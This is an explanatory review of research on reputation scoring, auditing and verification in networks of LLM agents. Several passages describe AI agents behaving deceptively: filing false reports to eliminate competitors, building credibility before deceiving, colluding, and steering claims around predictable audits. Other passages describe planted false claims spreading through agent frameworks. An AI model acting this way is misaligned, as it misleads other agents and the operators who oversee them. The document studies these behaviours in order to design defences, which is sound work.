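In *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity*, Kim and Murase (2025) compare reputations that are not updated until the next observation with reputations that go missing. *Indirect reciprocity* means helping others because it earns a good reputation, which later brings help from third parties. In the model, a donor can pay a cost *c* to give a recipient a larger benefit *b*. Everyone sees the same reputations, which are either good or bad.

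Cooperation is stable under exactly the same conditions whether observers see all actions or only some, provided that an unseen action leaves the donor's reputation unchanged. If observers see half of all actions, each reputation lasts twice as long on average, so a good reputation brings twice the benefit. This makes up for the lower chance that any one action affects the donor's reputation.

Kim and Murase call the other case *reputation fading*. A recipient's record is available with probability *q*, and otherwise both the donor and the observers treat the recipient as unknown. Cooperation now requires

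*qb* > *c*

If the benefit is 2 and the cost is 1, records must be available more than half the time. Nothing makes up for a missing record, because a good reputation doesn't last longer when others can't see it.

For a network of agents, this suggests that rare audits work better when scores stay fixed between audits than when they decay every period. The model's result depends on players staying long enough to be reassessed, and on all observers sharing the same view of each player. If each agent keeps its own opinion of the others, rarer observation makes those opinions diverge, which can destroy cooperation. An operator who audits rarely should therefore publish a single score for each agent.

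Kim and Murase also allow donors to punish bad recipients instead of just refusing to help them. If punishing costs the donor *k* and the recipient *l*, cooperation can be stable when *q*(*b* + *l*) is greater than both *c* and *k*, where *q* is the probability that a record is available. With a benefit *b* of 2, a cost *c* of 1, *k* = 0.5 and *l* = 4, records need to be available only slightly more than a sixth of the time. Full cooperation also requires donors to help unknown recipients.

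Whether punishment helps depends on the kind of error. It helps when records are missing or observers mistake an offence for good conduct, because most recipients still have a good reputation and donors seldom punish. When errors give cooperators a bad reputation, donors punish often, and everyone can end up worse off than if nobody cooperated. An operator with a high false-alarm rate should reduce it before increasing the penalty for a bad reputation.

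### Where an idle agent's score should settle

Per-period decay pulls a score toward zero. In a points system where zero is the starting value, that simply erases the record. On a scale from 0 to 1, however, zero means "never trust", so decay toward it treats inactivity as failure. Iftekhar, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *ReputationChain*, a system for scoring companies in supply chains, therefore let scores drift toward a neutral value of 0.5. With a fixed *λ*, the rule is

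*r* ← 0.5 + *λ*(*r* − 0.5)

The next table compares the two targets for agents that stay idle at *λ* = 0.95.

| Starting score | After 10 periods, toward 0 | After 10 periods, toward 0.5 | After 30 periods, toward 0 | After 30 periods, toward 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.59 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.44 |

If reputation decays toward zero, a formerly excellent agent that has been idle for 30 periods scores far below a newcomer at 0.5, so it would do better to return under a new name. Decay toward 0.5 avoids that but lets a bad agent wait until its record has nearly vanished. To prevent this, the operator can let good scores decay with time but let bad scores recover only through new audited claims.

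Iftekhar and colleagues also slow the drift for companies with many verified interactions. In 30 simulated runs, this led to 17% of honest newcomers being wrongly rated as untrustworthy, compared with 36% when the drift rate was fixed. But the half-life grows steadily with the number of interactions, so a very active agent could keep credit for past good behavior almost indefinitely. The researchers didn't test agents that build a good record and then turn bad. An operator who adopts the idea should cap the half-life.

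### Separate rates for good and bad conduct

With a single *λ*, forgetting old merit quickly conflicts with remembering faults long enough to deter them. Using separate rates for passes and faults removes much of this conflict. With *λ* = 0.85 for passes and 0.95 for faults, merit has a half-life of 4.3 periods, while the loss from a fault in a points system is still worth 16.8.

Making faults fade more slowly also lowers the scores of careful agents, because false alarms last longer too. In the worked example, audits wrongly flag a careful agent 5% of the time. Under the beta rule with one audit per period, its score settles around 0.85 when both rates are 0.85, and around 0.79 when the rate for faults is raised to 0.95. The score of an agent that never checks falls from 0.19 to 0.08. The gap grows slightly, but any threshold for trust must be lowered or careful agents will start to fail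 it.

*DRF* (2025), a framework for filtering LLM agents by reputation, instead varies how far each result moves the score. After good work, the score rises by

*w* × (1 − *r*) × *α*

where *w* is the task score and *α* sets the speed, so gains shrink as the agent approaches a perfect score. A separate coefficient controls losses, which are larger the worse the work. Iftekhar and colleagues discount good results that look suspicious, such as repeated successes between the same two companies, but always count bad results in full. Otherwise, colluding companies could use the discount to soften their own failures.

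### Penalties that grow with each false report

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026), agents compete for rewards and can report each other for breaking rules. A report is a claim that someone can check, and a false report can remove a competitor. The study compares ways of scoring agents by the reports they file.

With *g* reports confirmed and *n* rejected, an agent's score as a reporter is

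*r* = (*g* + 2)/(*g* + *φ* + 3)

This is the beta rule with a higher starting score of 0.67. The penalty *φ* for rejected reports takes one of three forms. Under the symmetric rule (RepVote), *φ* = *n*, so an agent needs two confirmed reports for each rejected one to keep its score from falling below 0.67. Under the fixed asymmetric rule, *φ* = 3*n*. Under the escalating rule (EscRepVote), the first rejected report counts 3, the second 6 and the third 9, so *φ* = 3*n*(*n* + 1)/2.

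When one agent reports another, the reporter's score is added to a running total of suspicion against the target. A small language model investigates once the total reaches 0.67. A newcomer's report is enough to trigger an investigation, but an agent with a lower score needs others to report the same target.

An agent could protect its score by mixing true reports with false ones. The table shows the score of an agent whose reports are false a quarter of the time.

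| Reports filed | Symmetric | Fixed asymmetric | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| 40 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

Ye and Steinhardt prove that these patterns hold in general. If a share *p* of an agent's reports is false, the symmetric score approaches 1 − *p*, and the fixed asymmetric score approaches (1 − *p*)/(1 + 2*p*). An agent can therefore stay above 0.67 forever if fewer than a third of its reports are false under the symmetric rule, or fewer than a seventh under the fixed asymmetric rule. Under the escalating rule, confirmed reports grow in proportion to the number of reports filed, while the penalty grows with the square of that number, so the score approaches zero for any *p* above zero.

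They also calculate how many false reports an agent can file without its score ever dropping below 0.67. An agent can file the most false reports by filing all its true ones first. Out of *N* reports, about *N*/3 can be false under the symmetric rule, *N*/7 under the fixed asymmetric rule and √(*N*/3) under the escalating one. For 300 reports, the exact limits are 100, 42 and 9.

The proof for the escalating rule also applies to honest agents, because their *p* is above zero too. A reporter that is wrong 5% of the time in good faith would drop below 0.67 after about 107 reports and keep falling. Forgetting fixes this. If both counts fade at *λ* = 0.95 per report, the honest reporter's score settles around 0.84, while an agent whose reports are false a quarter of the time settles around 0.27. But forgetting also makes some lying sustainable again, up to about 10% of reports. At *λ* = 0.85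 the limit is about 14%, no stricter than under the fixed asymmetric rule, so escalation is only worthwhile if the memory is fairly long.

The experiments used three simulated settings: marketing on social media, competing chatbot services and fishing from a shared lake. Half the agents in each setting were bad. The researchers made some of them by training a model on unrelated harmful material, such as bad advice and insecure code, and others by instructing a model to win by any means. Some of these instructions also hinted at abusing the reporting system. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds.

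At first, any report removed its target. In the marketing and chatbot settings, agents trained on the unrelated material filed many false reports, which removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. In the fishing setting, the same kind of agent reported mostly real violations. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that removing an overfisher helps everyone who shares the lake, whereas in the other two settings an agent benefits from removing any competitor.

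They then compared five rules across 12 combinations of setting and type of bad agent. They scored each rule on how readily it removed violators compared with compliant agents, where a score of 1 means it did no better than chance.

| Rule | Lowest result | Highest result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every reported agent | 0.74 | 3.14 |
| Remove the target if a small model confirms the report | 0.92 | 5.07 |
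| Also remove the reporter if the model rejects the report | 0.72 | 6.83 |
| Symmetric reputation | 1.25 | 7.65 |
| Escalating reputation | 1.77 | 4.47 |

The escalating rule was first or second in 11 of the 12 combinations and beat the symmetric rule in 10. In 8 combinations, it also used less of the checking model's effort than investigating every report. Removing reporters after one rejected report worked best when bad agents lied constantly, but it also removed good agents that had made an honest mistake. The reputation rules only reduce a false reporter's influence, so they are safer when an operator doesn't know what kind of agent to expect.

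The results support penalties that grow, but don't show how much of the benefit comes from the growth. The fixed asymmetric rule appears only in the proofs, so its performance in practice is unknown. In a separate test with four random seeds per combination, Ye and Steinhardt varied the size of the first penalty. A value of 3 was best in 6 of 9 combinations and a value of 1 in none, but the results varied erratically from one value to the next. The measure also counts which agents the rules removed, so it can't show whether the threat of losing reputation made any agent more honest.

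### Scoring agents when the truth emerges slowly

All the rules so far need someone to decide whether a claim was true or a check took place. *Credibility Governance* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied groups that get only weak, noisy evidence of the truth. In its simulation, 100 LLM agents repeatedly chose which of two scientific theories to support, and their support determined how resources were divided between the theories. The researchers arbitrarily designated one theory as true and let it progress somewhat faster. At the start, 70 agents favoured the false theory and 30 favoured the true one, including 10 that were very hard to sway.

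Each agent has a credibility score *C*, starting at 1, and its influence is its stated confidence multiplied by *e*^(2*C*). An agent whose credibility rises to 1.5 therefore has 2.7 times as much influence at the same confidence. Credibility rises when the public signal for the agent's chosen theory rises, and falls when it falls:

*C* ← *C* + 0.1 × (change in signal) × *e*^(−0.5 × share of support)

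The last factor makes the change larger for agents that back a theory before it becomes popular. The signal keeps 60% of its previous value each round. The rest comes from the change in the theory's support, weighted by its supporters' average credibility, minus a penalty for rapid growth that credible agents don't back.

He and colleagues compared this mechanism with three alternatives. In the first, an agent's influence depended on a stake that grew when its theory made progress. In the second, agents had equal votes and saw how popular each theory was. In the third, agents had equal votes and saw only noisy evidence of progress. Over 30 rounds, averaged across 10 trials, the credibility mechanism moved most support to the true theory. The groups using staking or popularity votes drifted further from the truth, and the group that saw only evidence improved slowly. After a burst of misinformation,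 the credibility mechanism also recovered most strongly and ended with the highest support for the true theory.

Removing any part of the mechanism made it worse. The most damaging change was to base credibility on a theory's short-term progress instead of on changes in its support. The progress measure was noisy, whereas shifts in support combined the judgements of many agents, so this result doesn't mean that popularity is generally a better guide than evidence. An operator whose audits detect 90% of faults has much better evidence than the progress measure provided, and should base reputation on the audits. The mechanism is more relevant to claims that no auditor can settle in time.

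The mechanism never tests whether a theory is true, so it works only if support tends to move toward the truth. In the simulation, the true theory's faster progress and the 10 steadfast agents moved support toward it. When the difference in progress was smaller, the group converged more slowly and less reliably, and with extreme noise every mechanism failed. A coordinated group could also raise support for a theory and gain credibility from the increase.

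He and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test agents that alternate between truth and deception to build credibility and then use it at a critical moment. Credibility doesn't decay in their mechanism, so an agent keeps the influence it has earned until its later choices lose support. They suggest adding decay or caps, along with light audits of the most influential agents and of sudden surges in support.

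## Deciding where and when in the network to check

He and colleagues suggested auditing the most influential agents, and a small change to the worked example shows why that could help. Suppose 10 of the 100 agents are hubs that send each claim to 12 recipients, while the other 90 send it to 2. The average is still 3 recipients, and if each message goes to a random agent, *R* is still 1.5.

Hubs relay only a tenth of the claims, because they are no more likely than other agents to receive one, but they send 40% of the messages. Auditing a random 10% of relayed claims leaves *R* at 1.37, assuming as before that the auditor withdraws flagged claims before recipients act. The same number of audits would cover every claim the hubs relay, which gives

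*R* = (0.9 × 2 × 0.5) + (0.1 × 12 × 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.96

False claims now die out, whereas random audits would have to cover 37% of relayed claims.

### What the operator loses when agents can predict audits

The calculation above covers only interception. Once the other 90 agents learn that nobody audits them, they have no reason to check claims. The next table compares three ways to use 10 audits per 100 relayed claims, with a penalty of 24 for unverified relaying. Both columns include the false claims that the auditor stops.

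| Where the audits fall | *R* if agents ignore penalties | *R* if agents respond to penalties |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 1.37 | 0.14 |
| Only on hubs | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| 5% of ordinary agents' claims, 55% of hubs' claims | 1.16 | 0.12 |

If agents respond to penalties, auditing only hubs is by far the worst choice, because then only the hubs check claims. The mixed plan works because it audits every agent with a probability above 4.9%, which is enough to make checking worthwhile when the penalty is 24. The operator can then use the remaining audits where they intercept the most false claims.

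An operator should concentrate all audits on hubs only if the agents don't respond to penalties. Even then, a deliberate liar who knows the plan can send its claim through ordinary agents. The earlier method for proving that an auditor kept to its published rate also works when rates differ between agents, as long as the operator publishes each agent's rate in advance.

### How much agents check when they decide for themselves

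Agents may do some checking without audits, and their position can affect how much. *AI Contagion in Social Networks* models this as a game between people who get information from each other and from AI systems. Each person *i* chooses a verification effort *x*ᵢ and receives

*x*ᵢ × (*v* + *φN*ᵢ) − (*m*/2) × *x*ᵢ²

Here *v* is the value of accuracy, and *N*ᵢ is the total effort of the person's neighbours, weighted by the attention the person gives each. The parameter *φ* measures how much more productive checking becomes when neighbours check too, and *m* sets how strongly effort reduces the person's payoff. The model lowers *v* when AI-generated content is more common or less accurate, on the assumption that this makes verification harder. In the model, people therefore check least when they most need to, but this result follows from the assumption.

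The best effort for each person is

*x*ᵢ = *x*₀ + *ψN*ᵢ

where *x*₀ = *v*/*m* and *ψ* = *φ*/*m*. Since neighbours' efforts depend on their own neighbours in turn, the equations have to be solved together. In the solution, each person's effort equals *x*₀ times their *Katz–Bonacich centrality*. This measure starts at 1 for every node, then adds *ψ* for each one-step walk along the links from that node, *ψ*² for each two-step walk, and so on, with each walk also multiplied by the weights of its links. The sum is finite, and the equilibrium unique, if *ψ* times the largest eigenvalue of the link matrix is below 1.

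Take four nodes, with one hub linked to three others, every link weight equal to 1 and *ψ* = 1/3. If the hub's centrality is *H* and each outer node's is *L*, then

*H* = 1 + (3 × *L*/3) = 1 + *L*

*L* = 1 + *H*/3

The solution is *H* = 3 and *L* = 2, so the hub checks 1.5 times as much as each of the others. The largest eigenvalue is √3, or about 1.73, and a third of that is about 0.58, well below 1.

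In the model, the share of circulating error that disappears each period is a base rate plus a multiple of average effort. Suppose the base rate is 10%, the multiple is 1 and *x*₀ is 0.15. Average effort in the four-node network is then 0.15 × 2.25 = 0.34, so about 44% of the error disappears each period. This removal lowers the error's growth factor from 1.73 per period to 0.97, so the error slowly fades. If people ignored their neighbours' efforts, average effort would be 0.15, the factor would be 1.30 and the error would grow. These figures leave out new errors from AI systems.

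The game is a poor guide to placing checks. Its removal rate depends only on average effort, so a hub's check removes no more error than any other node's. The difference between hubs and other nodes also disappears under the paper's assumption that each person's attention weights sum to 1. In the four-node network, each outer node would then give all its attention to the hub, and the hub would give a third of its attention to each outer node. Every node's centrality would be 1.5 if the network neither amplified nor damped what passed through it.

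A more useful result in the paper concerns networks in which a small core broadcasts to a large periphery and pays little attention to it. In such networks, for a fixed filtering budget, filtering what the most influential nodes receive from AI systems reduces risk more than filtering equally across all nodes. A node's influence depends on who listens to it, directly or through others. With attention weights that sum to 1, the hub of the four-node network has half of all long-run influence and each outer node has a sixth. An error that starts at the hub therefore does three times as much lasting damage as one that starts at an outer node. An operator can estimate influence from logs that show whose messages each agent uses.

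### How position affected spread in six agent frameworks

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of network position in six frameworks for building teams of LLM agents. LangChain and MetaGPT pass work along a chain, CrewAI and LangGraph route it through a supervisor in a star, and agents in AutoGen and CAMEL broadcast to each other. The researchers identified three weaknesses, which they call cascade amplification, topological sensitivity and consensus inertia.

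To measure *cascade amplification*, researchers planted a plausible but outdated notice about a data source in the first agent's instructions, then counted the agents that repeated the notice or relied on it. In five of the six frameworks tested, every agent did, even in some teams with a reviewer.

Xie and colleagues' model gives each agent a chance of adopting a claim from each neighbour that holds it, and a chance each round of dropping it again. When the model was fitted to four network shapes, the adoption chance was between 37% and 92% and the chance of dropping the claim was at most 2.5%, so agents almost never corrected themselves. In the model, a claim initially spreads if the adoption chance times the network's largest eigenvalue exceeds the chance of dropping it. This test can mislead in a one-way chain, where the largest eigenvalue is zero and the test predicts no spread, yet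 a claim can still pass through every agent. Xie and colleagues describe the test as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of risk.

*Topological sensitivity* means that the damage depends on where a false claim enters. In both star frameworks, a false claim planted with the supervisor infected the whole system. With a worker as the entry point, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. A worker's error spreads only if the supervisor adopts it, so the best place to check in a star is the supervisor's outgoing messages, which carry both its own errors and any it has accepted from workers.

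*Consensus inertia* means that errors become harder to correct as later work builds on them. The researchers corrected a false claim at different steps of a workflow and counted the rounds of contaminated material that had built up by then. The count was 1.0 at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6. A late correction has more to clean up, but the count would rise with time even if agents accepted late corrections as readily as early ones.

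How a false claim was worded mattered at least as much as where it was inserted. A plainly stated claim seldom corrupted the team's final output, although one combination of framework and task reached 47%. A claim worded to look legitimate corrupted 77 to 100% of final outputs in five frameworks and 32 to 52% in CrewAI. LangGraph and CrewAI are both star networks, yet their rates differed, so an operator can't judge the risk from the network's shape alone.

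### Tracing each claim's lineage

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that sits between the agents and leaves their links unchanged. It keeps a *lineage graph*, a record of where each claim came from and which other claims support or contradict it. For every message, the software follows four steps:

1. It splits the message into single claims and compares each with the claims it has already confirmed. Claims that follow from confirmed ones pass, and claims that contradict them are blocked.
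2. It decides whether to verify the remaining, uncertain claims. An operator can choose to verify none of them, only those from hubs, or all of them.
3. It verifies the selected claims against outside evidence. Claims that it can neither confirm nor refute keep an "uncertain" label and don't count as confirmed.
4. It returns a message containing blocked claims to the sender, with the conflicting evidence and an instruction to rewrite it. After a set number of attempts, it removes any claims that are still false and sends the rest.

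The next table gives averages over three frameworks, one of each shape, and three kinds of attack. A usable output is both complete and uncorrupted.

| Defence | Uncorrupted outputs | Usable outputs | Tokens per usable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent reviews its own message | 32% | 32% | 12,749 |
| Lineage, no uncertain claims verified | 89% | 88% | 21,227 |
| Lineage, hubs' uncertain claims verified | 93% | 91% | 30,844 |
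| Lineage, all uncertain claims verified | 94% | 93% | 57,610 |
| AGrail, which screens whole messages | 79% | 11% | 19,902 |
| A guard on the routes messages may take | 76% | 16% | 13,323 |

Screening whole messages and guarding routes stopped many false claims, but mostly by preventing the team from finishing its work. Lineage tracking removed individual claims and let the rest of the work continue. It achieved most of its benefit without verifying uncertain claims, which fits Cao and Dou's finding that claims stayed largely intact when their source and evidence status were attached.

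Some results were weaker than the averages. Without verification of uncertain claims, only 58% of LangGraph's outputs stayed uncorrupted under one attack. Verifying the hub's claims raised this to 86%, and verifying every agent's gave 85%. In AutoGen, where agents broadcast to each other, verifying only hubs' claims brought no gain under the same attack (95%, compared with 97% without verification). These results support checking by position when a network has a clear hub. However, the researchers never verified the same number of claims at random positions, so the results don't directly compare checking by position with random checks.

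Detection achieved almost nothing unless the software also blocked what it found. With blocking and rewriting switched off, only 3.1% of outputs stayed uncorrupted, compared with 2.2% with no defence, and the system used more than four times as many tokens as the undefended one.

These results probably overstate how well the defence works, because the software verified claims against a knowledge base that the researchers had built themselves, and the attacks didn't adapt to the defence.

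### Placing several checks in a clustered network

In a star network, the obvious place for a check is the central agent. In a network of several clusters, checking the best-connected agents can cover one cluster several times and neglect another. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) studies this problem with a model in which each agent holds a numerical estimate and moves it toward its neighbours' estimates. Agents chosen as correctors also move their estimates toward the truth. The aim is to choose the correctors that minimize how far random disturbances push estimates from the truth, averaged over the network.

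Itkin's method picks correctors one at a time, each time adding the agent that most reduces the average disturbance, given the correctors already chosen. A second corrector close to the first adds little, so the method tends to spread them out. It always achieves at least 63% of the largest reduction possible with the same number of correctors.

Itkin compared three methods on 15 agents in three tightly linked groups of five, joined in a row by single links. With 8 correctors, the measure of disturbance fell from 9.1 to 2.3 under this method, 2.5 under random placement and 2.9 when the agents with the most links became correctors. Counting links did worse than random placement, probably because nearly all agents in this network have the same number of links, so the count doesn't help to spread correctors across the groups.

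The advantage over random placement was small, perhaps because more than half of the agents were correctors. Itkin hasn't tested the method with language models, and the 63% guarantee applies only to this measure of disturbance. Still, the method suggests a reasonable way to place checks in a real network, by adding them one at a time and simulating the spread again after each one.

### When a correction arrives late

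A verifier takes time to find evidence, and by then the agent may have changed its estimate. Itkin's model includes this delay. If all agents make the same error *x*, their neighbours don't pull them in any direction, and the model reduces to

*x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*) − *s* × *x*(*t* − *D*)

where *s* is the strength of the correction and *D* is the delay in rounds. Suppose the error has been 1 for several rounds and *s* is 0.8. Without delay, the error falls to 0.2 and then 0.04. With a delay of two rounds, it falls to 0.2, then −0.6, then −1.4, because each correction responds to an error the agents no longer have. The estimate later swings back to 2.15, and the swings keep growing. Corrections shrink the error in the long run only if *s* stays below a limit that falls as the delay grows.

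| Delay in rounds | Strength must stay below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.28 |

For a delay of *D* rounds, where *D* is at least one, the limit on correction strength is 2 sin(π/(4*D* + 2)). At delays of two rounds or more, agents linked to a neighbour that always holds the truth tolerate stronger corrections, provided they move toward their neighbours gradually.

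Weak correction also leads to large errors. If faulty agents push the estimate off by 0.1 every round, a stable system settles at an error of 0.1/*s*, where *s* is the correction strength. The error stays above 0.16 with a delay of two rounds and above 0.35 with a delay of five, whatever strength the operator chooses. In this model, only faster verification can lower these minimums.

Itkin tested part of this with six language models on eight numerical questions. A program computed the corrections from the true answer, and the prompt told the agents to follow them. At a correction strength of 0.5, estimates strayed to both sides of the truth in 58 to 100% of runs with a five-round delay, compared with 0 to 4% without delay. Estimates also varied significantly more with the delay in five of the six models. These results show that agents pass on a delayed correction they are told to follow,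 but not that ordinary fact-checking produces the same swings, because the program imposed the correction rule.

The second test was closer to fact-checking. Three agents discussed 400 factual questions with four peers that always gave wrong answers, while a verifier running on the same model supplied notes based on evidence. In the later rounds, the share of correct answers was about 78% without delay and 79% with a five-round delay on one set of questions, and 60% and 61% on the other. Agents often declined to answer, so the data aren't enough to determine whether delay made errors fluctuate more or less. The study also had no comparison without a verifier, so it doesn't show that evidence kept the answers stable.

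The limit on strength probably matters most for quantities such as a budget or a delivery date, which agents can overcorrect. For a claim that is simply true or false, an error can't go below zero. In Itkin's simplified model of that case, swings occur only if something keeps introducing new errors. A simple precaution for both kinds of claim is to record which version each correction refers to and discard the correction if the agent has since changed the claim.

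### After an audit finds a false claim

By the time an auditor flags a claim, other agents may already hold it. In the worked example, an average of 2.5 agents have relayed a false claim after one generation and 8.1 after three, counting the agent that introduced it. A *recall* is an instruction to everyone who received the claim to stop using it and to undo what they did because of it. If agents pass the recall along the same path and at the same speed as the claim, it never catches up. The operator should use the lineage record to notify every recipient directly.

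When every agent in the worked example checks and auditors test whether claims are true, 83% of recalls made after a single flag would withdraw true claims. Requiring a second, independent audit to agree would cut that share to about 22% and add roughly 6 audits per 100. The operator can ask recipients to hold off on using the claim after the first flag and to undo work based on it only after the second.

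*Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (Sharma, Uttam and Kumar, 2026) proposes a recall system for mobile phone networks. In these networks, one company's agents use another company's software tools, and may keep using a faulty tool because nobody tells them that its owner has restricted it. Whenever a tool loses trust, the proposed system notifies the companies whose agents use it. The system also searches a log for changes the tool made in the previous 72 hours, then follows recorded dependencies to find the affected services. In the paper's invented example, the tool made 847 changes to 12 radio cells, which the system traces to 3 services. The operator can review those services first instead of reversing every recent change.

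A 72-hour search window may be too short when audits are rare. At a 10% audit probability and a 90% detection rate, an agent that starts relaying false claims will relay about 11 on average before an audit flags one. If it relays one a day, a 72-hour search would usually miss most of them. At that rate, the search has to go back about 32 days to reach the first false claim in 95% of cases.

The proposal also lowers trust in tools that depend on the faulty one. Trust runs from 0 to 100, and a *damping factor* reduces the penalty at each step away from the fault:

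penalty = original penalty × 0.5^(number of steps)

A fault that takes 18 points from one tool takes 9 from each tool that depends on it directly, 4.5 from each tool one step further away and 2.25 from each tool one step beyond that. The penalty stops after these three steps, and no tool receives it twice for the same fault. A direct dependent that starts at 95 therefore falls to 86, still above the threshold of 70 for closer monitoring.

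Damping reduces the loss for each tool, but the total loss across the network can still grow. If every tool has three dependents, the total loss is 27 points at the first step, 40.5 at the second and about 61 at the third. The total would shrink with distance only if the damping factor were below one third. Repeated faults also add up. Three separate faults of 18 points would take the dependent tool from 95 to 68 and put it under monitoring, even if it had checked everything it received.

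An agent's distance from a false claim in the network is a crude substitute for evidence of what the agent did. If lineage records show which agents used the claim, the operator can audit those agents more often for a while and penalise only those that skipped a check. There is no need to lower trust in other agents merely because they could have received the claim.

In Sharma and colleagues' system, the faulty tool also loses trust gradually. However low its score falls, a trusted tool spends at least 24 hours in a monitored state, where it can still make changes, before the system restricts it to reading. This protects tools from a brief false alarm, but at the rate in the paper's example, a faulty tool could make about 280 more changes in that time unless the agents that use it stop on their own. An operator can avoid most of this damage by immediately holding the tool's new claims and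 changes, while taking longer to decide how far to lower its reputation.

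## Weighing the cost of verification against the damage contained

Checks and audits use effort that agents could spend on other work. Past some point, further checking costs more than the damage it prevents.

### The total cost of a claim

Let *v* be the share of agents that check every claim, and *h* the harm done each time a false claim misleads an agent, in the same units as the cost of a check. If a claim reaches all 100 agents, the checks cost 100*v*. One claim in ten is false, and a false claim misleads 1/(1 − *R*) agents on average when *R* is below 1. Since *R* = 1.5(1 − 0.9*v*), the total cost per claim is

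cost = 100*v* + 0.1*h*/(1.35*v* − 0.5)

for any *v* above about 0.37. More checking always adds to the first term, while the reduction in harm gets smaller and smaller. The total is lowest at

*v* = (0.5 + √(0.00135*h*))/1.35

If *h* is 100, the best share is about 0.64, and the total cost is about 91, of which 64 comes from checks. If *h* is 20, the best share is about 0.49. Having everyone check is best only if *h* is above about 535.

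| Share of agents that check | Cost of checks | Total cost, *h* = 100 | Total cost, *h* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 450 | 90 |
| 49% | 49 | 111 | 61 |
| 64% | 64 | 91 | 69 |
| 80% | 80 | 97 | 83 |
| 100% | 100 | 112 | 102 |

The formula doesn't cover the first row, where *R* is 1.5. That row's average of 45 misled agents comes from the earlier findings that about 24% of false claims die out early and a large cascade reaches about 58 agents.

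These figures are approximate. A claim that spreads like those in the worked example reaches only about 65 agents on average, so the checking term would be less than 100*v*, and the best share at *h* = 100 would be nearer 0.71. The harm term comes from the cascade formula and shares its limits, so it is too high close to the threshold. The total is also calculated as if checks never reject a true claim and harm is proportional to the number of agents misled.

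Checking too little is riskier than checking too much. Suppose the chance of adoption is 0.6 instead of 0.5, so that *R* without checks is 1.8. With 64% of agents checking, *R* stays below 1, at 0.76, and the total cost at *h* = 100 rises from 91 to 106. With 49% checking, *R* is just above 1, and false claims can spread widely. An operator who is unsure of *R* should therefore have a larger share of agents check than the formula gives.

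Audits add to the total verification effort. Suppose all 100 agents relay a claim and each audit takes as much effort as two checks. A 10% audit probability then means 10 audits per claim on average, equivalent to 20 checks. Auditing 2% of relays with a penalty of 59 is an equally strong deterrent and takes the effort of 4 checks.

### Getting only some agents to check

Penalties alone won't produce a share of 64% if all agents are alike. The deterrence condition holds either for all of them or for none, so the network matches either the first or the last row of the table.

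One solution is for the operator to name 64 agents as checkers, pay them for the extra work and penalise only them for missed checks. Another is to use a random draw to assign every agent 64% of its claims to check. The draw gives the same *R*, divides the work evenly and lets auditors ignore relays that required no check. If the network has hubs, assigning checks by position may achieve more with fewer checks.

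Differences in cost can also lead only some agents to check. If the cost of a check is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 across agents, a penalty of about 13 at a 10% audit probability is enough to make the 63% with the lowest costs check. The total at *h* = 100 then falls to about 80, because the agents with the highest costs don't check. But copies of one model with the same tools probably have nearly identical costs, so most operators will have to assign checking duties.

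### One check that serves many agents

Having 64 agents verify the same claim wastes effort, and it may contain less damage than the formula suggests. The formula assumes that each check independently has a 90% chance of catching a false claim. If the agents run the same model on the same evidence, they will tend to miss the same claims. In the extreme case, every check misses the same tenth of false claims. These then spread as if nobody had checked them, and the total cost at *h* = 100 rises from 91 to about 129.

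Agents can avoid repeating a check by reusing a record of it. One agent checks the claim before anyone relays it, signs a record of the evidence and the result, and attaches the record to the claim. Later agents only verify the signature, which takes almost no work. One claim in a hundred is then false and unnoticed, and each of these misleads about 45 agents. At *h* = 100, the expected harm is 45 and the total cost is 46, half the total with 64 agents checking. If a second agent independently checks the claim before release, the total cost falls to 6.5.

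Agents may trust a signed claim too much. If the signature raised the chance of adoption from 0.5 to 0.8, a missed false claim would mislead about 88 agents instead of 45. The total with one check would then be 89, nearly as much as with 64 separate checks. With two independent checks it would still be only 11, so a record that many agents rely on should have at least two.

*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) proposes similar records for agents' abilities. An independent evaluator tests an agent and signs the result, so that every potential client can rely on the same careful evaluation. Mittal acknowledges that this moves the problem to the evaluator, which an agent could bribe. The proposal therefore requires the test to be public, so that anyone can rerun it, and its transcript to be kept in a log that nobody can alter. The evaluator can also post a bond, which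 it forfeits to harmed clients if a rerun shows that the results were inflated.

Rerunning a test exposes invented results but not a biased choice of test, and agents can benefit from colluding until clients have seen enough results of their own. Records also go out of date, so in Mittal's design they expire after a set time, or immediately if the agent's underlying model changes. A record about a claim needs an expiry date too, since a claim like "order 81 is unpaid" may become false within hours. Clients that trust no evaluator can still test an agent themselves with tasks whose answers they know, at a higher cost.

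### What verification adds along a chain

Mittal's title refers to George Akerlof's account of the used-car market, in which buyers who can't tell good cars from bad ones pay only an average price, so owners of good cars leave the market. An agent that spends money on being reliable faces the same problem if a careless competitor can advertise the same skill. In Mittal's model, honest advertising becomes the better choice once an agent loses more than it gains by faking a skill.

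In a simulation of the model, agents choose whether to pay to raise their reliability from 55% to 92%, and revise their choice over many rounds. When clients accept advertisements at face value, almost no agent pays, and reliability falls to 55%. When faking a skill costs 1.5 times what it earns, 58% of agents pay, and clients who choose among them get close to 92% reliability.

Mittal then calculates how often a chain of five agents produces a correct result. Without verification, the figure is about 5%. With the more reliable agents and a check at each step that catches half of the errors, it stays above 80%. This gain combines the effects of better agents and verification.

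| Reliability of each agent | No checks | Check at every step |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 5% | 28% |
| 92% | 66% | 82% |

Better agents account for most of the improvement. Among reliable agents, five checks raise the chance of a correct result by about 16 percentage points, so they are justified if a correct result is worth more than about 32 checks. Among unreliable agents, checks raise that chance by more, but most results are still wrong.

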